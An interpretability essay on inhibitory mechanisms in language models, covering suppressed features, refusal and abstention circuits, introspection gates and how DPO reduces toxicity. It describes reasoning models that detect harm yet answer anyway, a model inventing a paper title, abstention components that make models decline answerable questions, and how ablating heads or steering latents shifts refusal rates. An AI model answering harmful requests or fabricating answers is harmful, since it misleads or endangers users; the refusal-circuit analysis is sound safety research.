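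A large $E^-$ doesn't establish that a feature is suppressed for a reason. Suppose a target receives 1,000 tiny edges from unrelated features, half of them 0.1 and half -0.1. Then $E^+$ and $E^-$ are both 50, and removing all the inhibition would activate almost any feature. Superposition caused the same problem for tense images. It helps to require that removing one feature, or a small group of related features, activates the target. $E^+$ and $E^-$ also depend on how researchers divide the activations into features. Merging two sources with edges of 3 and -2 into one source with an edge of 1 lowers both sums by 2, although $h_t$ stays the same.

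Studies also define "inhibitory" differently. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) reports that 65% to 89% of edges in models of gene activity are inhibitory, but it calls an edge inhibitory when removing the source lowers the target. By the definition used here, those edges are excitatory.

### Silence caused by a threshold

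A feature can be silent without any other feature suppressing it if its own threshold is too high. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Hidden, Not Deleted*, created such a feature in a small autoencoder that compresses 16 features into four dimensions. They gave features A and B opposite directions, then froze the part that compresses the inputs and trained the output for B to stay near zero.

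The output for B no longer distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. Its AUROC, the probability that a random input with B scores higher than a random input without it, was 0.505, about the same as guessing. Restoring only the output's original bias raised this to 0.815, so much of the information about B had evidently remained below the ReLU's threshold.

Making a silent output respond is not sufficient evidence that it represents a suppressed feature. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value made the output large, but it responded more to A alone than to B alone. A test for a suppressed feature should therefore include inputs on which the feature ought to stay silent, like the article in the numerical example.

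The recovery also depended on keeping the compression fixed. When Samanta and colleagues trained the compression at the same rate as the rest, restoring the bias gave an AUROC of only 0.501. The silent output looked the same in both cases, but in the second, most of the accessible information about B was gone.

### The "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known example of a suppressed feature comes from a companion study to *Circuit Tracing* that applied its method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model produced an apology stating that it had no record of him. When the prompt was only the beginning of a sentence about him, not formatted as a conversation, the model continued it with "Pickleball".

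In the graph for the apology, features related to sports promoted the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a human and an assistant activated this group directly. So did features for unfamiliar names, which seem to activate by default when a name appears. The "can't answer" features are apparently active by default when the model acts as an assistant.

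When asked about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". The "can't answer" features were inactive or only weakly active, and they received negative edges from features for known entities and known answers. The researchers could see these edges because they had learned from the Batkin prompt which silent features to look for.

They then tested the circuit by changing features:

- Activating the known-answer features on the Batkin question inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess.
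- Inhibiting the known-answer features on the Jordan question sometimes produced answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".
- Activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question did not make the model decline to answer.

The first two results support the inhibitory account. The third is unexpected if unfamiliar-name features promote the refusal, unless inhibition from the Jordan features outweighs them. The changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activations, so the circuit probably contains only part of the mechanism.

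Inhibition can also occur when it shouldn't. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave the title of a famous paper he didn't write. Several known-entity features were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and they inhibited the "can't answer" features. When the researchers turned the known-entity features down far enough, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model declined to answer. The features responding to Karpathy's name had apparently suppressed the refusal even though the model couldn't recall a paper of his. This case study explains one made-up answer well but doesn't show how many others have the same cause.

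### Known and unknown entities in Gemma

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had found related features in Google's Gemma 2 models. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong. For each SAE latent, they measured how often it was active on the last token of each kind of name. The score for detecting known entities is the difference

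$$s^{\text{known}} = f^{\text{known}} - f^{\text{unknown}}$$

where each $f$ is the fraction of names on which the latent was active. Reversing the sign gives the score for unknown entities. The best latents of both kinds worked across all four categories. One activated on "Michael Jordan", and another on the misspelling "Michael Joordan".

The researchers then steered the chat version of Gemma 2 2B with these latents on 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the unknown-entity direction made the model refuse almost every time, while adding the known-entity direction lowered the refusal rate only slightly. Changing the model's weights so that no component could write along the unknown-entity direction made refusals much rarer. The effects were similar but weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

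Both studies found that whether the model recognizes a name affects whether it answers. In Gemma, the strongest effect came from the unknown-entity latent, which could even make the model decline to say where LeBron James was born. In Haiku, however, activating unfamiliar-name features wasn't enough to make the model decline a question about Michael Jordan. Steering strength may explain the difference, since Ferrando and colleagues added vectors about twice as long as the residual stream vector.

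The Gemma results also don't establish that one latent suppresses the other. The unknown-entity latent is usually silent on famous names, but this could be either because the known-entity latent suppresses it or because nothing excites it. Removing the known-entity latent on famous names and checking whether the unknown-entity latent activates would help distinguish these explanations.

The SAEs were trained on the base model, yet their latents affected refusals in the chat model. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused the base model's ability to recognize entities. This fits the Haiku circuit, in which the conversation format triggers refusal by default and recognizing the name suppresses it.

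### Whether declining is the default

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu et al., 2026) studied ten newer models and found what looks like the opposite arrangement. It measured the commit-abstain margin, the difference between the highest logit among tokens that begin an answer and the highest among tokens that begin an admission of ignorance. On questions with no available answer, 27% of margins still favored answering.

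The components in the first 80% of the layers pushed the margin toward answering, both when the models wrongly answered and when they correctly declined. A correction toward declining came later but was often too weak. In this account, these models answer by default and the correction sometimes fails to prevent it, whereas Haiku declines by default but sometimes answers anyway.

The two accounts may be compatible because they measure different things. The margin's layer-by-layer breakdown counts only what each component adds directly toward the two tokens. If an early feature activates a "can't answer" feature in a later layer, its support for declining appears only at that later layer. The models and questions also differ. Some questions came with a text that lacked the answer, so recognizing a name wouldn't be enough to decide whether to respond.

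The labels in the newer study also need care. Nguyen and colleagues trained a gate for each attention head and MLP layer to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. They called a component "commitment-promoting" if its gate stayed open under pressure to close. But a component that promoted declining only on unanswerable questions would get the same label, because its gate would also stay open.

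This could explain a result they describe as counterintuitive. Removing the "commitment-promoting" components caused more switches from declining to answering (31.7%) than from answering to declining (3.4%). Moderately amplifying the "abstention-promoting" components reduced wrongly answered questions from 29.6% to 19.7% but raised wrongly declined ones from 32.0% to 41.5%. These components seem to make models more reluctant to answer in general, without making them better at recognizing what they can't answer.

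### Suppression through attention

A feature can also be silent because an attention head doesn't bring it any input. Ferrando and colleagues found that steering with the unknown-entity latent made the heads that normally retrieve facts about an entity attend to it less. A graph with fixed attention weights can't explain this effect.

In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) extended attribution graphs to cover attention scores. An attention score depends on a query and a key, so they split it into contributions from pairs of features, one from the query side and one from the key side. A negative contribution means the pair makes the head attend less to that key's position.

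Researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku whether a banana is yellow. One set of attention heads, called concordance heads, attends to "banana" when the color fits, and another set, called discordance heads, attends to it when the color doesn't. The combination of "yellow" and "banana" raised the concordance heads' attention scores and lowered those of the discordance heads. Replacing "yellow" with "red" reversed these effects. A feature for discordant statements, which receives its input through the discordance heads, was active only for "red".

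When the color is yellow, this feature may have no large negative edges. The suppression happens one step earlier, where the heads are kept from delivering the positive edges. Both $E^+$ and $E^-$ could then be near zero, and splitting the incoming edges by sign would wrongly suggest that nothing had suppressed the feature. To test the mechanism, the researchers strengthened "red" and weakened "yellow" in the query. The discordance heads then attended more to "banana", and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

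With the extended method, Kamath and colleagues can calculate negative contributions at every position, but they still have to search through them by hand to find the important ones.

### Gates that support a default "No"

Experiments on introspection, a model's ability to report on its own internal state, show another default response that other features suppress. Researchers add a vector for a concept such as "bread" to the residual stream and ask the model whether it detects an injected thought. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts in Gemma 3 27B. At the main setting, the model reported roughly 39% of the injections and gave no false positives.

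The researchers selected as candidate gates the 200 transcoder features that most lowered the logit of "Yes" relative to "No". Many of these were most active when no concept vector was injected. Adding or subtracting a vector lowered their activations, so a plot of activation against injection strength forms an inverted V.

A single transcoder feature can't produce this shape on its own, because its pre-activation changes in only one direction as the injection gets stronger. The study explains it with earlier features called evidence carriers, each of which becomes more active as the stream moves in a particular direction and has a negative weight to the gate. Suppose $s$ is the strength of the injection and two carriers respond to opposite directions. A simplified gate would be

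$$g(s) = \text{ReLU}\big(b - k\,\text{ReLU}(s) - k\,\text{ReLU}(-s)\big) = \text{ReLU}(b - k|s|)$$

With $b = 10$ and $k = 2$, the gate's activation is 10 without an injection, 4 at $s = \pm 3$, and 0 at $s = \pm 5$. In the real model, hundreds of thousands of carriers cover many directions. Some respond to particular concepts, such as geological terms when the injected concept is granite. Others respond to interjections and informal transitions.

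The main interventions moved features between their values with and without an injection. The paper calls the first kind ablation, but for a gate this means turning it back up to its default level:

| Intervention | Detection before | Detection after |
|---|---|---|
| Return gates to their default values during an injection | 39.5% | 10.1% |
| Return about 441,000 carriers to their default values during an injection | 38.6% | 13.8% |
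| Copy the gates' values under injection into a run without one | 0% | Up to 25.1% |
| Copy the carriers' values under injection into a run without one | 0% | About 10.5% |

Fewer than 200 gates had a larger effect than all the carriers together. Returning the carriers to their default values at the main injection strength roughly doubled the activation of the top-ranked gate, from about 1,700–2,300 to 3,800–5,950 across six concepts. Doing the same to features with only weak weights to the gate made little difference. The researchers selected carriers partly for their negative weights to the gates, so an increase was likely, but its size suggests the inhibition matters when the model runs.

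For the 200 strongest features that promote "Yes", selected in the same way, neither returning them to default nor copying them into a run without an injection had a meaningful effect. The model therefore seems to report an injection mainly because support for "No" weakens, rather than because support for "Yes" grows.

### A strong response but a weak prediction

The top-ranked gate's activation has a correlation of -0.851 with injection strength, but only -0.228 with whether the model detects the injection. In a linear model, the gate's activation therefore accounts for only about 5% of the variation in detection. The carriers also suppressed this gate for "monuments", a concept the model never detected.

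The study suggests that detection fails when the suppression is insufficient. The negative correlation fits this, but it is too weak for one gate to explain most failures. Together, 4,500 transcoder features predicted 62% of the variance in detection rates between concepts. The gates' large effect as a group is also consistent with many gates each contributing a little.

The inverted V was much weaker in the base model, where reports of detecting an injection were about as common without an injection as with one. The gates therefore seem to develop mostly during later training. The inverted V remained when the researchers removed the direction responsible for refusing harmful requests, so the default "No" isn't simply that kind of refusal.

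Researchers disagree about which components are responsible. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* found no single attention head that mattered much, while *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) describes a small circuit of attention heads that recurs in three families of models. Researchers also disagree about whether detection amounts to introspection. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models can detect injections but asks whether they represent their own state or merely react to an irregularity and then report it. The inverted V is compatible with both interpretations, since a gate whose activation falls after a disturbance in almost any direction could be part of either process.

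### What the top examples leave out

The inputs that most strongly activate the top-ranked gate are passages just before an emphatic "no", such as "a resounding NO". A researcher could correctly conclude from these that the feature is connected with negative answers, but not that it is active by default when the model is asked about injected thoughts, or that hundreds of thousands of other features can suppress it. Similarly, the top examples of a "can't answer" feature show an assistant declining to answer, but they don't show that recognizing a famous name usually prevents this.

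Finding the inputs that minimize a feature's activation wouldn't fill the gap either. Even a ranking by pre-activation would mix inputs where other features suppress the feature with inputs where nothing drives it, like the question and the article in the numerical example. A vector that researchers add to the model lowers the gates, and no dataset of ordinary text contains that vector.

Researchers found both circuits by comparing two nearly identical runs, with a familiar or unfamiliar name in one case and with or without an injection in the other. In each case, a feature that was silent or weakened in one run was clearly active in the other. Hesse and colleagues' test for encoded absences in vision uses a similar comparison. But a researcher has to guess which change will release a suppressed feature, and if none of the prompts do, the feature stays at zero in every run and the comparison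 misses it.

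## Whether safety-relevant circuits are mostly inhibitory

Examples alone can't establish whether inhibition is more common in safety-relevant circuits than elsewhere, or whether safety training mostly teaches a model to suppress outputs. Some of the best-known examples in language models involve safety or honesty, such as the heads that help Llama 2 avoid a forbidden word, but inhibition also occurs on ordinary text, as in copy suppression.

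The idea is easier to test as three separate questions, each with its own base rate:

| Do safety behaviors rely more often on... | Base rate needed |
|---|---|
| negative activations? | Share of all units in the same model with negative activations |
| components that lower a stated output? | Share of such components in circuits for other behaviors |
| inhibitory edges between features? | Share of negative edges in graphs for other behaviors |

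The base rates matter because if half of all neurons have negative activations, finding the same share among the neurons behind a safety behavior doesn't show that those neurons are unusual. Published data can answer the question about negative activations for one behavior in four models. For outputs and edges, there are case studies for and against the circuits being mostly inhibitory, but no comparable counts.

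### How preference training reduces toxicity

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a common method of safety training. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred continuation $y_+$ and a worse one $y_-$. The method trains the model $\pi$ to favor the preferred continuation more than a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does, usually a copy from before training, by minimizing

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi(y_+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

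where $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count.

An earlier account held that DPO makes models less toxic by lowering the activations of a few "toxic" MLP neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, tested this in four models. They trained each model on 24,576 preference pairs and had it continue 1,199 prompts that tend to produce toxic text. A separate classifier scored the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

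To find toxic neurons, they trained a linear probe to separate toxic from harmless comments, which gave them a toxicity direction $w$ in the final residual stream. They then took the 256 neurons whose output vectors point most nearly along $w$. In the model from before DPO, they set these neurons to their average activations from after DPO. If toxic neurons explained DPO's effect, this change alone should have reproduced most of it:

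| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share of the drop from 256 toxic neurons | Share from the four groups described below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 24% | 121% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3% | 85% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 94% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16% | 117% |

Toxic neurons explain only 2.5% to 24% of the effect. To find the rest, Yang and colleagues measured how much each neuron's contribution to the toxicity direction fell during training:

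$$\Delta_i = (m_i v_i - m_i' v_i') \cdot \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Here $m_i$ is the neuron's average activation, $v_i$ is its output vector, and the primes mark the values after DPO. Between 52% and 58% of neurons contributed less to toxicity after training, and the others contributed more. The lower toxicity is therefore the net result of many small changes in both directions.

The neurons with a positive $\Delta_i$ fall into four groups, based on whether the output vector points toward or away from toxicity and whether the activation before DPO was positive or negative. Giving all four groups their post-DPO activations reproduced 85% to 121% of the drop.

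These percentages are less impressive given that the four groups together contain more than half of all MLP neurons. The groups also exclude every neuron that DPO moved in the wrong direction, and Yang and colleagues say this is probably why they can outperform DPO itself. The experiment does show that the effect is spread over very many neurons.

### The base-rate test

Yang and colleagues report what share of each model's neurons had negative activations before DPO, and how the neurons that reduced toxicity divide among the four groups. Adding up the two groups with negative activations gives the comparison we need:

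| Model | Negative among all neurons | Negative among neurons that reduced toxicity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 87.3% | 90.0% | +2.7 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.0% | 49.9% | -0.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.9% | 49.9% | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 50.1% | +0.1 |

In the three larger models, neurons with negative activations are exactly as common among the neurons that reduced toxicity as in the whole model. The 90% for GPT-2 Medium is barely above the base rate, so it is little evidence that DPO works through negative activations.

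Rounding probably doesn't explain the remaining 2.7 points in GPT-2 Medium. The model has 98,304 MLP neurons, and 57,501 of them reduced toxicity. Based on these numbers, about 60% of the neurons with negative activations reduced toxicity, compared with 46% of those with positive activations.

This gap may have nothing to do with safety. Yang and colleagues found a weak tendency for activations to move toward zero during DPO, which they consider a statistical artifact (regression to the mean). When a negative activation rises toward zero, the neuron's contribution to toxicity falls only if its output vector points away from toxicity. When a positive activation falls toward zero, the contribution falls only if the vector points toward toxicity. If somewhat more than half of GPT-2 Medium's output vectors point away from the toxicity probe, the drift toward zero alone would produce a gap in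 this direction.

### Why the gated models come out at one half

The 50% in Llama, Gemma and Mistral follows from their architecture. Yang and colleagues attribute the many negative activations to GELU and SiLU. This fits GPT-2 Medium, where most pre-activations are below zero, but in the other three models the activation's sign also depends on the linear input.

The sign is also partly a convention in these gated models. Reversing it turns a neuron with a positive activation and a toxic output vector into an equivalent one with a negative activation and an output vector that points away from toxicity. Nothing in training favors one version over the other, so the two should be equally common. The group sizes match this prediction almost perfectly:

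| Model | Toward toxicity, positive | Away, negative | Toward toxicity, negative | Away, positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 6.9% | 50.9% | 39.1% | 3.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25.4% | 25.5% | 24.4% | 24.6% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 28.8% | 28.6% | 21.3% | 21.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.7% | 29.8% | 20.3% | 20.2% |

In gated models, the four groups amount to two. The first two columns contain neurons that pushed the model toward toxicity before DPO and push less afterwards, and the last two contain neurons that already pushed against toxicity and push harder afterwards. The sign of an activation has no fixed meaning in these models, so the test of negative activations could hardly have come out differently, whatever DPO does. The test is informative only for GPT-2 Medium.

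If we take toxicity as the output and zero as the baseline, the neurons in the last two columns of the same table are the ones that lower the output. They make up 49% of the toxicity-reducing set in Llama and 41% to 43% in the others. DPO therefore doesn't act mainly through neurons that lower toxicity, and if anything, more of the change comes from neurons that stop raising it. Yang and colleagues don't report how common the two types are among all neurons, so we can only presume a base rate of about half.

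The first two columns have a larger combined share in the models where activations drifted more toward zero. The correlation between a neuron's activation and its later change was 0.35 in Mistral, 0.26 in GPT-2 Medium, 0.10 in Gemma and 0.03 in Llama, and the combined share falls in the same order (59.5%, 57.8%, 57.4%, 50.9%). Four models are too few to be sure, but the drift could account for the whole imbalance between the first two columns and the last two.

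The number of neurons in each group doesn't measure how much the group matters. Yang and colleagues' experiments might have measured this, but they changed the groups one after another, so each group's measured effect depends on the order. In Mistral, changing the neurons with toxic vectors and positive activations lowered toxicity by 0.005. Also changing the neurons with vectors that point away from toxicity and negative activations lowered it by another 0.195. By the symmetry above, these two groups should be interchangeable, so most of the difference must come from the order. Changing each group on its own, and in several orders, would give a fairer comparison.

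### Vectors that point away from toxic language

Some neurons have output vectors that point almost exactly opposite to the toxicity direction. Yang and colleagues multiplied these vectors by -1 and projected them onto the vocabulary, and the top tokens were often swear words and insults. A positive activation of such a neuron therefore lowers the logits of swear words. Yang and colleagues call the vectors anti-toxic and describe DPO as promoting anti-toxicity by raising these neurons' activations.

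The reversed vectors show which tokens the neurons suppress, but not which they promote. Those might be polite alternatives, unrelated tokens, or no particular group, and the token lists for the unreversed vectors would help to tell. In gated models, the label "inhibitory" is as much a convention as the sign of the activation.

In GPT-2 Medium, half of the toxicity-reducing neurons have a vector that points away from toxicity and an average activation slightly below zero, so each adds a tiny amount of toxicity. DPO raises the activation toward zero, which mostly removes this contribution. We could describe this as promoting anti-toxicity if the baseline is the neuron's earlier activation, or as removing a small source of toxicity if the baseline is zero.

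Yang and colleagues' main caveat is that toxicity may not be a single direction. From the 128 most toxic output vectors in GPT-2 Medium, they extracted three directions, which correspond to strong swear words, milder insults and sexual terms. About 74.7% of all output vectors pointed toward at least one of these directions and away from another, and the changes during DPO were mixed in the same way for 74.3% of neurons. They concluded that the four groups can't be defined on all three directions at once.

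If the sign of a vector's alignment with each of three directions were chosen by a coin flip, the signs would conflict for 75% of vectors, which is almost exactly what was observed. So for most neurons, whether the output vector counts as toxic or anti-toxic probably reflects a tiny projection that could have had either sign.

Yang and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a neuron's activation changed and how toxic its output vector was, and they describe the changes as largely random. They report that activations within each group moved in the direction that reduces toxicity, but the definition of the groups guarantees this. Because the output vectors barely changed, a neuron with a toxic output vector can have a positive $\Delta_i$ only if its activation fell.

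### Evidence for excitation

Refusing a harmful request is a more distinct decision than changing the wording of a continuation to reduce toxicity, and its best-documented circuit is mostly excitatory. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Haiku to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. The model refuses because the mixture produces a toxic gas, although it will advertise either product separately. Its refusals almost always begin with "I", so they traced the edges that led to that word.

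The researchers then looked for a general pattern, using graphs for 200 varied harmful requests and weights between features that don't depend on a single prompt. Several dozen features were consistently influential when the model refused. Features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in computer systems, give positive input to more general "harmful request" features, which in turn activate features that produce a refusal.

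The features for particular dangers are active mostly on text like that used in pretraining, while the harmful-request features are active mostly in conversations with an assistant. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining data contained very few refusal features. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learns about many separate kinds of harm during pretraining and that later training connects them to a shared refusal. If so, safety training mostly adds excitatory connections.

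However, attribution graphs are biased toward such a result. A graph of a refusal shows what raised the refusal features but leaves out any features that other features suppressed. The same study found inhibition when it compared two prompts, in the circuit where known names suppress the "can't answer" features.

Studies from 2026 also describe refusal as a signal that passes from detecting harm to writing a response. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that, in a multilingual model, the direction separating harmful from harmless requests is clearest in the middle layers. The change in the residual stream that accompanies a refusal is largest in late layers and nearly orthogonal to the harm direction, with an absolute cosine of at most 0.10. If the model refused by deleting its representation of harm, this change would point against the harm direction, so the cosine would be strongly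 negative. Instead, the model apparently writes something new to the residual stream.

*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) similarly found that refusal in OLMo-3-7B-Instruct depends on a narrow signal about harm, while the model's moral judgments draw on a broader range of moral content. The causal test used 42 pairs of requests in that model, and one of the other models in a follow-up comparison, a Llama, seemed to use the broader content for refusal too. *How Alignment Routes* (2026) looks for the components that connect detected content to a response, and the sign of those connections would matter most for our question. These studies fit an excitatory chain, but none of the results described here includes a count of positive and negative connections.

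Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, searched three pretrained models that had no safety training for small sets of neurons that can produce refusals by themselves. They gave every MLP neuron an on-off switch and trained the switches to make the model write refusals, with a penalty for leaving many neurons on. The unmodified models refused 16% to 48% of harmful requests in a dataset that the search hadn't used. With only the selected neurons on, fewer than 1% of the total, the models refused all of them.

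This is evidence that the parts needed to write a refusal exist before safety training. Any set of neurons that can write refusals must include some that make the words in a refusal more likely. The result is weaker evidence that these neurons recognize harm, because a circuit that gave the same refusal to every prompt would also score 100% on harmful ones.

The method also can't measure how much of the circuit is inhibitory, because a switch shows only whether a neuron belongs to the circuit, not whether it raises or lowers anything. When Yu and colleagues repeated the search from scratch on the same model, the circuits shared only 26% of their combined neurons. That is far more than the 0.4% expected from random sets of that size, but a count of inhibitory and excitatory neurons in one circuit still might not hold for the next.

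### Evidence for inhibition

Some attention heads lower refusal directly. In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) trained a linear probe on the residual stream of reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. They applied the probe at every token to predict whether the model would refuse. In several poorly aligned models, the probe's refusal score rose during the reasoning, stayed high, and then dropped sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. These models had apparently detected that the request was harmful but answered anyway. Well-aligned models showed little or no drop.

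The drop occurs at a fixed sequence of tokens that closes the reasoning, where the model has to fetch information from earlier positions through attention. Yin and colleagues therefore measured each head's contribution at that point:

$$s = W^\top \Delta h + b$$

$\Delta h$ is what the head alone adds to the residual stream, and $W$ and $b$ are the probe's weights and constant. A small number of heads, mostly in deeper layers, had strongly negative effects on the refusal score. Removing about 3% of the heads brought the share of harmful responses below 10%. Two of the unmodified models gave harmful responses to between 19% and 38% of requests.

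The researchers chose 3% as a cutoff and also tried 1% and 10%, so it isn't an estimate of how common refusal-lowering heads are. Counting negative scores would be a problem too, because the formula gives a head that writes nothing a score of $b$ rather than zero. This doesn't affect the ranking, but it could change how many heads fall below zero. Yin and colleagues add that removing heads can harm unrelated abilities because of superposition, and that self-repair can hide part of a head's effect.

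These heads count against the idea that safety relies on inhibition, because they inhibit the safe response. Refusal seems to build up through the reasoning until these heads reduce it. The known-entity features in Claude 3.5 Haiku similarly make the model less cautious. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) reports that some of the features refusal depends on stay inactive because other active features suppress them.

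The clearest case of inhibition supporting a safety behavior comes from Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), a collection of preliminary results. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 multiple-choice questions in a test with two options per question. When a statement that the user intended to do harm came first, accuracy fell to 48.1%, about chance.

The model still represented the right answer in most cases. A feature that marks correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one for about 93% of the questions. But the attention heads that normally fetch the correct option no longer attended to it reliably. A feature labeled "refuse and redirect" interacted with features for harmful phrases, which lowered the heads' attention scores. The researchers confirmed with an intervention that this feature contributes to the behavior.

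The researchers compared the strength of this interaction with the strengths for 1,000 random pairs of features in one of the heads. It was 3.4 standard deviations below the average, so this pair lowers attention unusually strongly. If the strengths follow a normal distribution, about one random pair in 3,000 would be as negative. But a model has many millions of possible pairs, and the researchers singled out this feature partly because of its strong negative interactions. To tell whether safety-relevant circuits are especially inhibitory, we would also need to know how often equally negative pairs occur in circuits for other behaviors.

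Some evidence suggests that inhibitory features are common. Lindsey and colleagues frequently found features in late layers that activate just before a particular word and lower that word's probability. One suppresses "Austin" in a question about the capital of Texas, and another suppresses "rabbit" in a rhyming poem. They suspect that these features regulate confidence, much like the suppression neurons in the last layers of GPT-2 and Pythia. Because inhibitory features appear in tasks unrelated to safety, finding a few in a refusal circuit shouldn't surprise us.

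### Inhibiting harm and strengthening refusal

*REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, August 2026) describes a method that allows a more direct comparison between lowering one response and raising another. It uses SAEs for Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a model without safety training that rarely refuses. The tests used 900 harmful requests presented as ordinary tasks.

Their method takes two actions while the model writes. It sets to zero the latents that most support the harmful continuation the model has begun, which it identifies separately for each prompt. It also strengthens a fixed set of latents that are more active when the model writes refusals than when it writes ordinary or harmful answers. The table compares the results with an older method that only strengthens refusal latents:

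| Method | Harmful response | Clear refusal | Other safe response | Broken text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 90.3% | 3.7% | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Older method, refusal latents only | 65.0% | 2.3% | 13.7% | 19.0% |
| Both actions | 26.3% | 63.7% | 7.3% | 2.7% |

The older method differs in other ways too, so Ding and colleagues also tested each of their two actions alone. Inhibiting the harmful latents reduced harmful responses, but many of the new responses were safe without being refusals. Strengthening the refusal latents produced more refusals but left many harmful responses. Only the combination both reduced harmful responses and produced more refusals.

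This makes sense because lowering the logits of one continuation makes all the others more likely, and most of those aren't refusals. Raising the logits of a refusal helps only if those of the harmful continuation aren't already much higher.

The intervention removes latents that excite a harmful continuation, which doesn't require any feature to have a negative edge to another. A model could get the same result by never activating those latents, so the comparison isn't evidence that a trained model needs inhibition to refuse. The experiment also changes a model from outside, and safety training might produce a different solution.

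### Why the examples may mislead

The published examples aren't a random sample, and several selection effects influence which signs they show. One is that researchers test components by removing them, and removing a component that lowers refusal has a visible effect only if the model has room to refuse more. If a model already refuses 98% of harmful requests, removing such a component can raise the rate by at most 2 points, which would be hard to notice. In a model that refuses 65%, removing it could raise the rate by up to 35 points. Refusal-lowering heads are therefore easiest to find in poorly aligned models, which is where Yin and colleagues found them. In well-aligned models, the same tests will mostly find components that support refusal.

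Describing refusal as producing an apology or as withholding an answer also suggests a sign before anyone has measured one. The same component may look excitatory if a researcher measures its effect on the apology, and inhibitory if they measure its effect on the missing answer. The ambiguity of signs under softmax makes this worse.

In a small example from Lindsey and colleagues, the model could begin its refusal of one prompt with either "I" or "However". A group of refusal features promoted "I" and suppressed "However". The features were therefore both excitatory and inhibitory, but examining only one of the words would have revealed only one of these effects.

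Some tools discard the sign of a feature's influence when summarizing it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines a feature's influence on the output as a signed quantity, but its measure of cumulative influence adds up absolute values. This is sensible for finding important features, but a summary of the most influential ones won't show how many of them lowered the output. Readers would have to check the underlying data, which keeps the signs.

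### The missing experiment

What nobody seems to have done is count positive and negative edges in graphs for safety behaviors and in matched graphs for other behaviors. If $A_e$ is the weight of edge $e$, a useful summary of each graph is the share of the total weight that is negative:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_{A_e < 0} |A_e|}{\sum_e |A_e|}$$

For edges of 4, 2, -1 and -1, half are negative but $\rho$ is only 0.25. Reporting both numbers would help, because thousands of tiny edges caused by superposition will push the share of negative edges toward 50%. Researchers should therefore drop weak edges before counting, using the same cutoff on absolute size for both signs.

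Most of the tools needed to test this already exist. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) generated up to 200 attribution graphs per model for nine openly available transcoders. It used passages of ordinary text, 8 to 20 tokens long, on which the model predicted the next token correctly but without complete certainty. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2025) computes the sum, mean and standard deviation of the edge weights in each graph to detect reasoning errors. Adding up the positive and negative weights separately would take little extra work.

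The matching is harder because a refusal begins at the start of an assistant's reply, where many things differ from the middle of a sentence. Ordinary passages would therefore give only a general base rate. A closer comparison would use requests that the model declines for harmless reasons, such as a request to describe a missing attachment. Those replies can begin with the same word, so the graphs would be for the same output. A third set could contain harmless requests that the model answers, worded as similarly as possible to the harmful ones. In every set, the target should be the difference between the logit of the chosen first word and that of its closest competitor, so that "negative" always means the same thing.

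Even small differences between prompts can affect the share of inhibitory edges. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* has the largest signed count so far, measuring 96,892 edges in models of gene activity by removing features. About 24% were inhibitory, meaning that removing the source made the target more active. With the same model and SAEs, the share was 20% for one set of cells and 11% for another. If a change of input can nearly halve the share in a model that has nothing to do with safety, a difference between refusals and a single comparison set wouldn't prove much.

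The unit of analysis should be the prompt, since edges in the same graph aren't independent. Suppose $\rho$ has a standard deviation of 5 percentage points across graphs. With 200 graphs in each set, the difference between the two averages would have a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/200} = 0.5$ points, so the experiment could reliably detect a 2-point difference. Repeating it with several models and transcoders would show whether the result depends on how a particular dictionary divides up the activations.

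A standard attribution graph would still miss silent features and suppression through attention, which are the kinds of inhibition most important to find in this comparison. For each feature that is silent on one prompt but active on the matched prompt, researchers would have to record the incoming edges on both prompts. To capture cases like the refuse-and-redirect feature, they would also need the extended method that covers attention scores, and they should count that method's negative contributions separately from negative edges.
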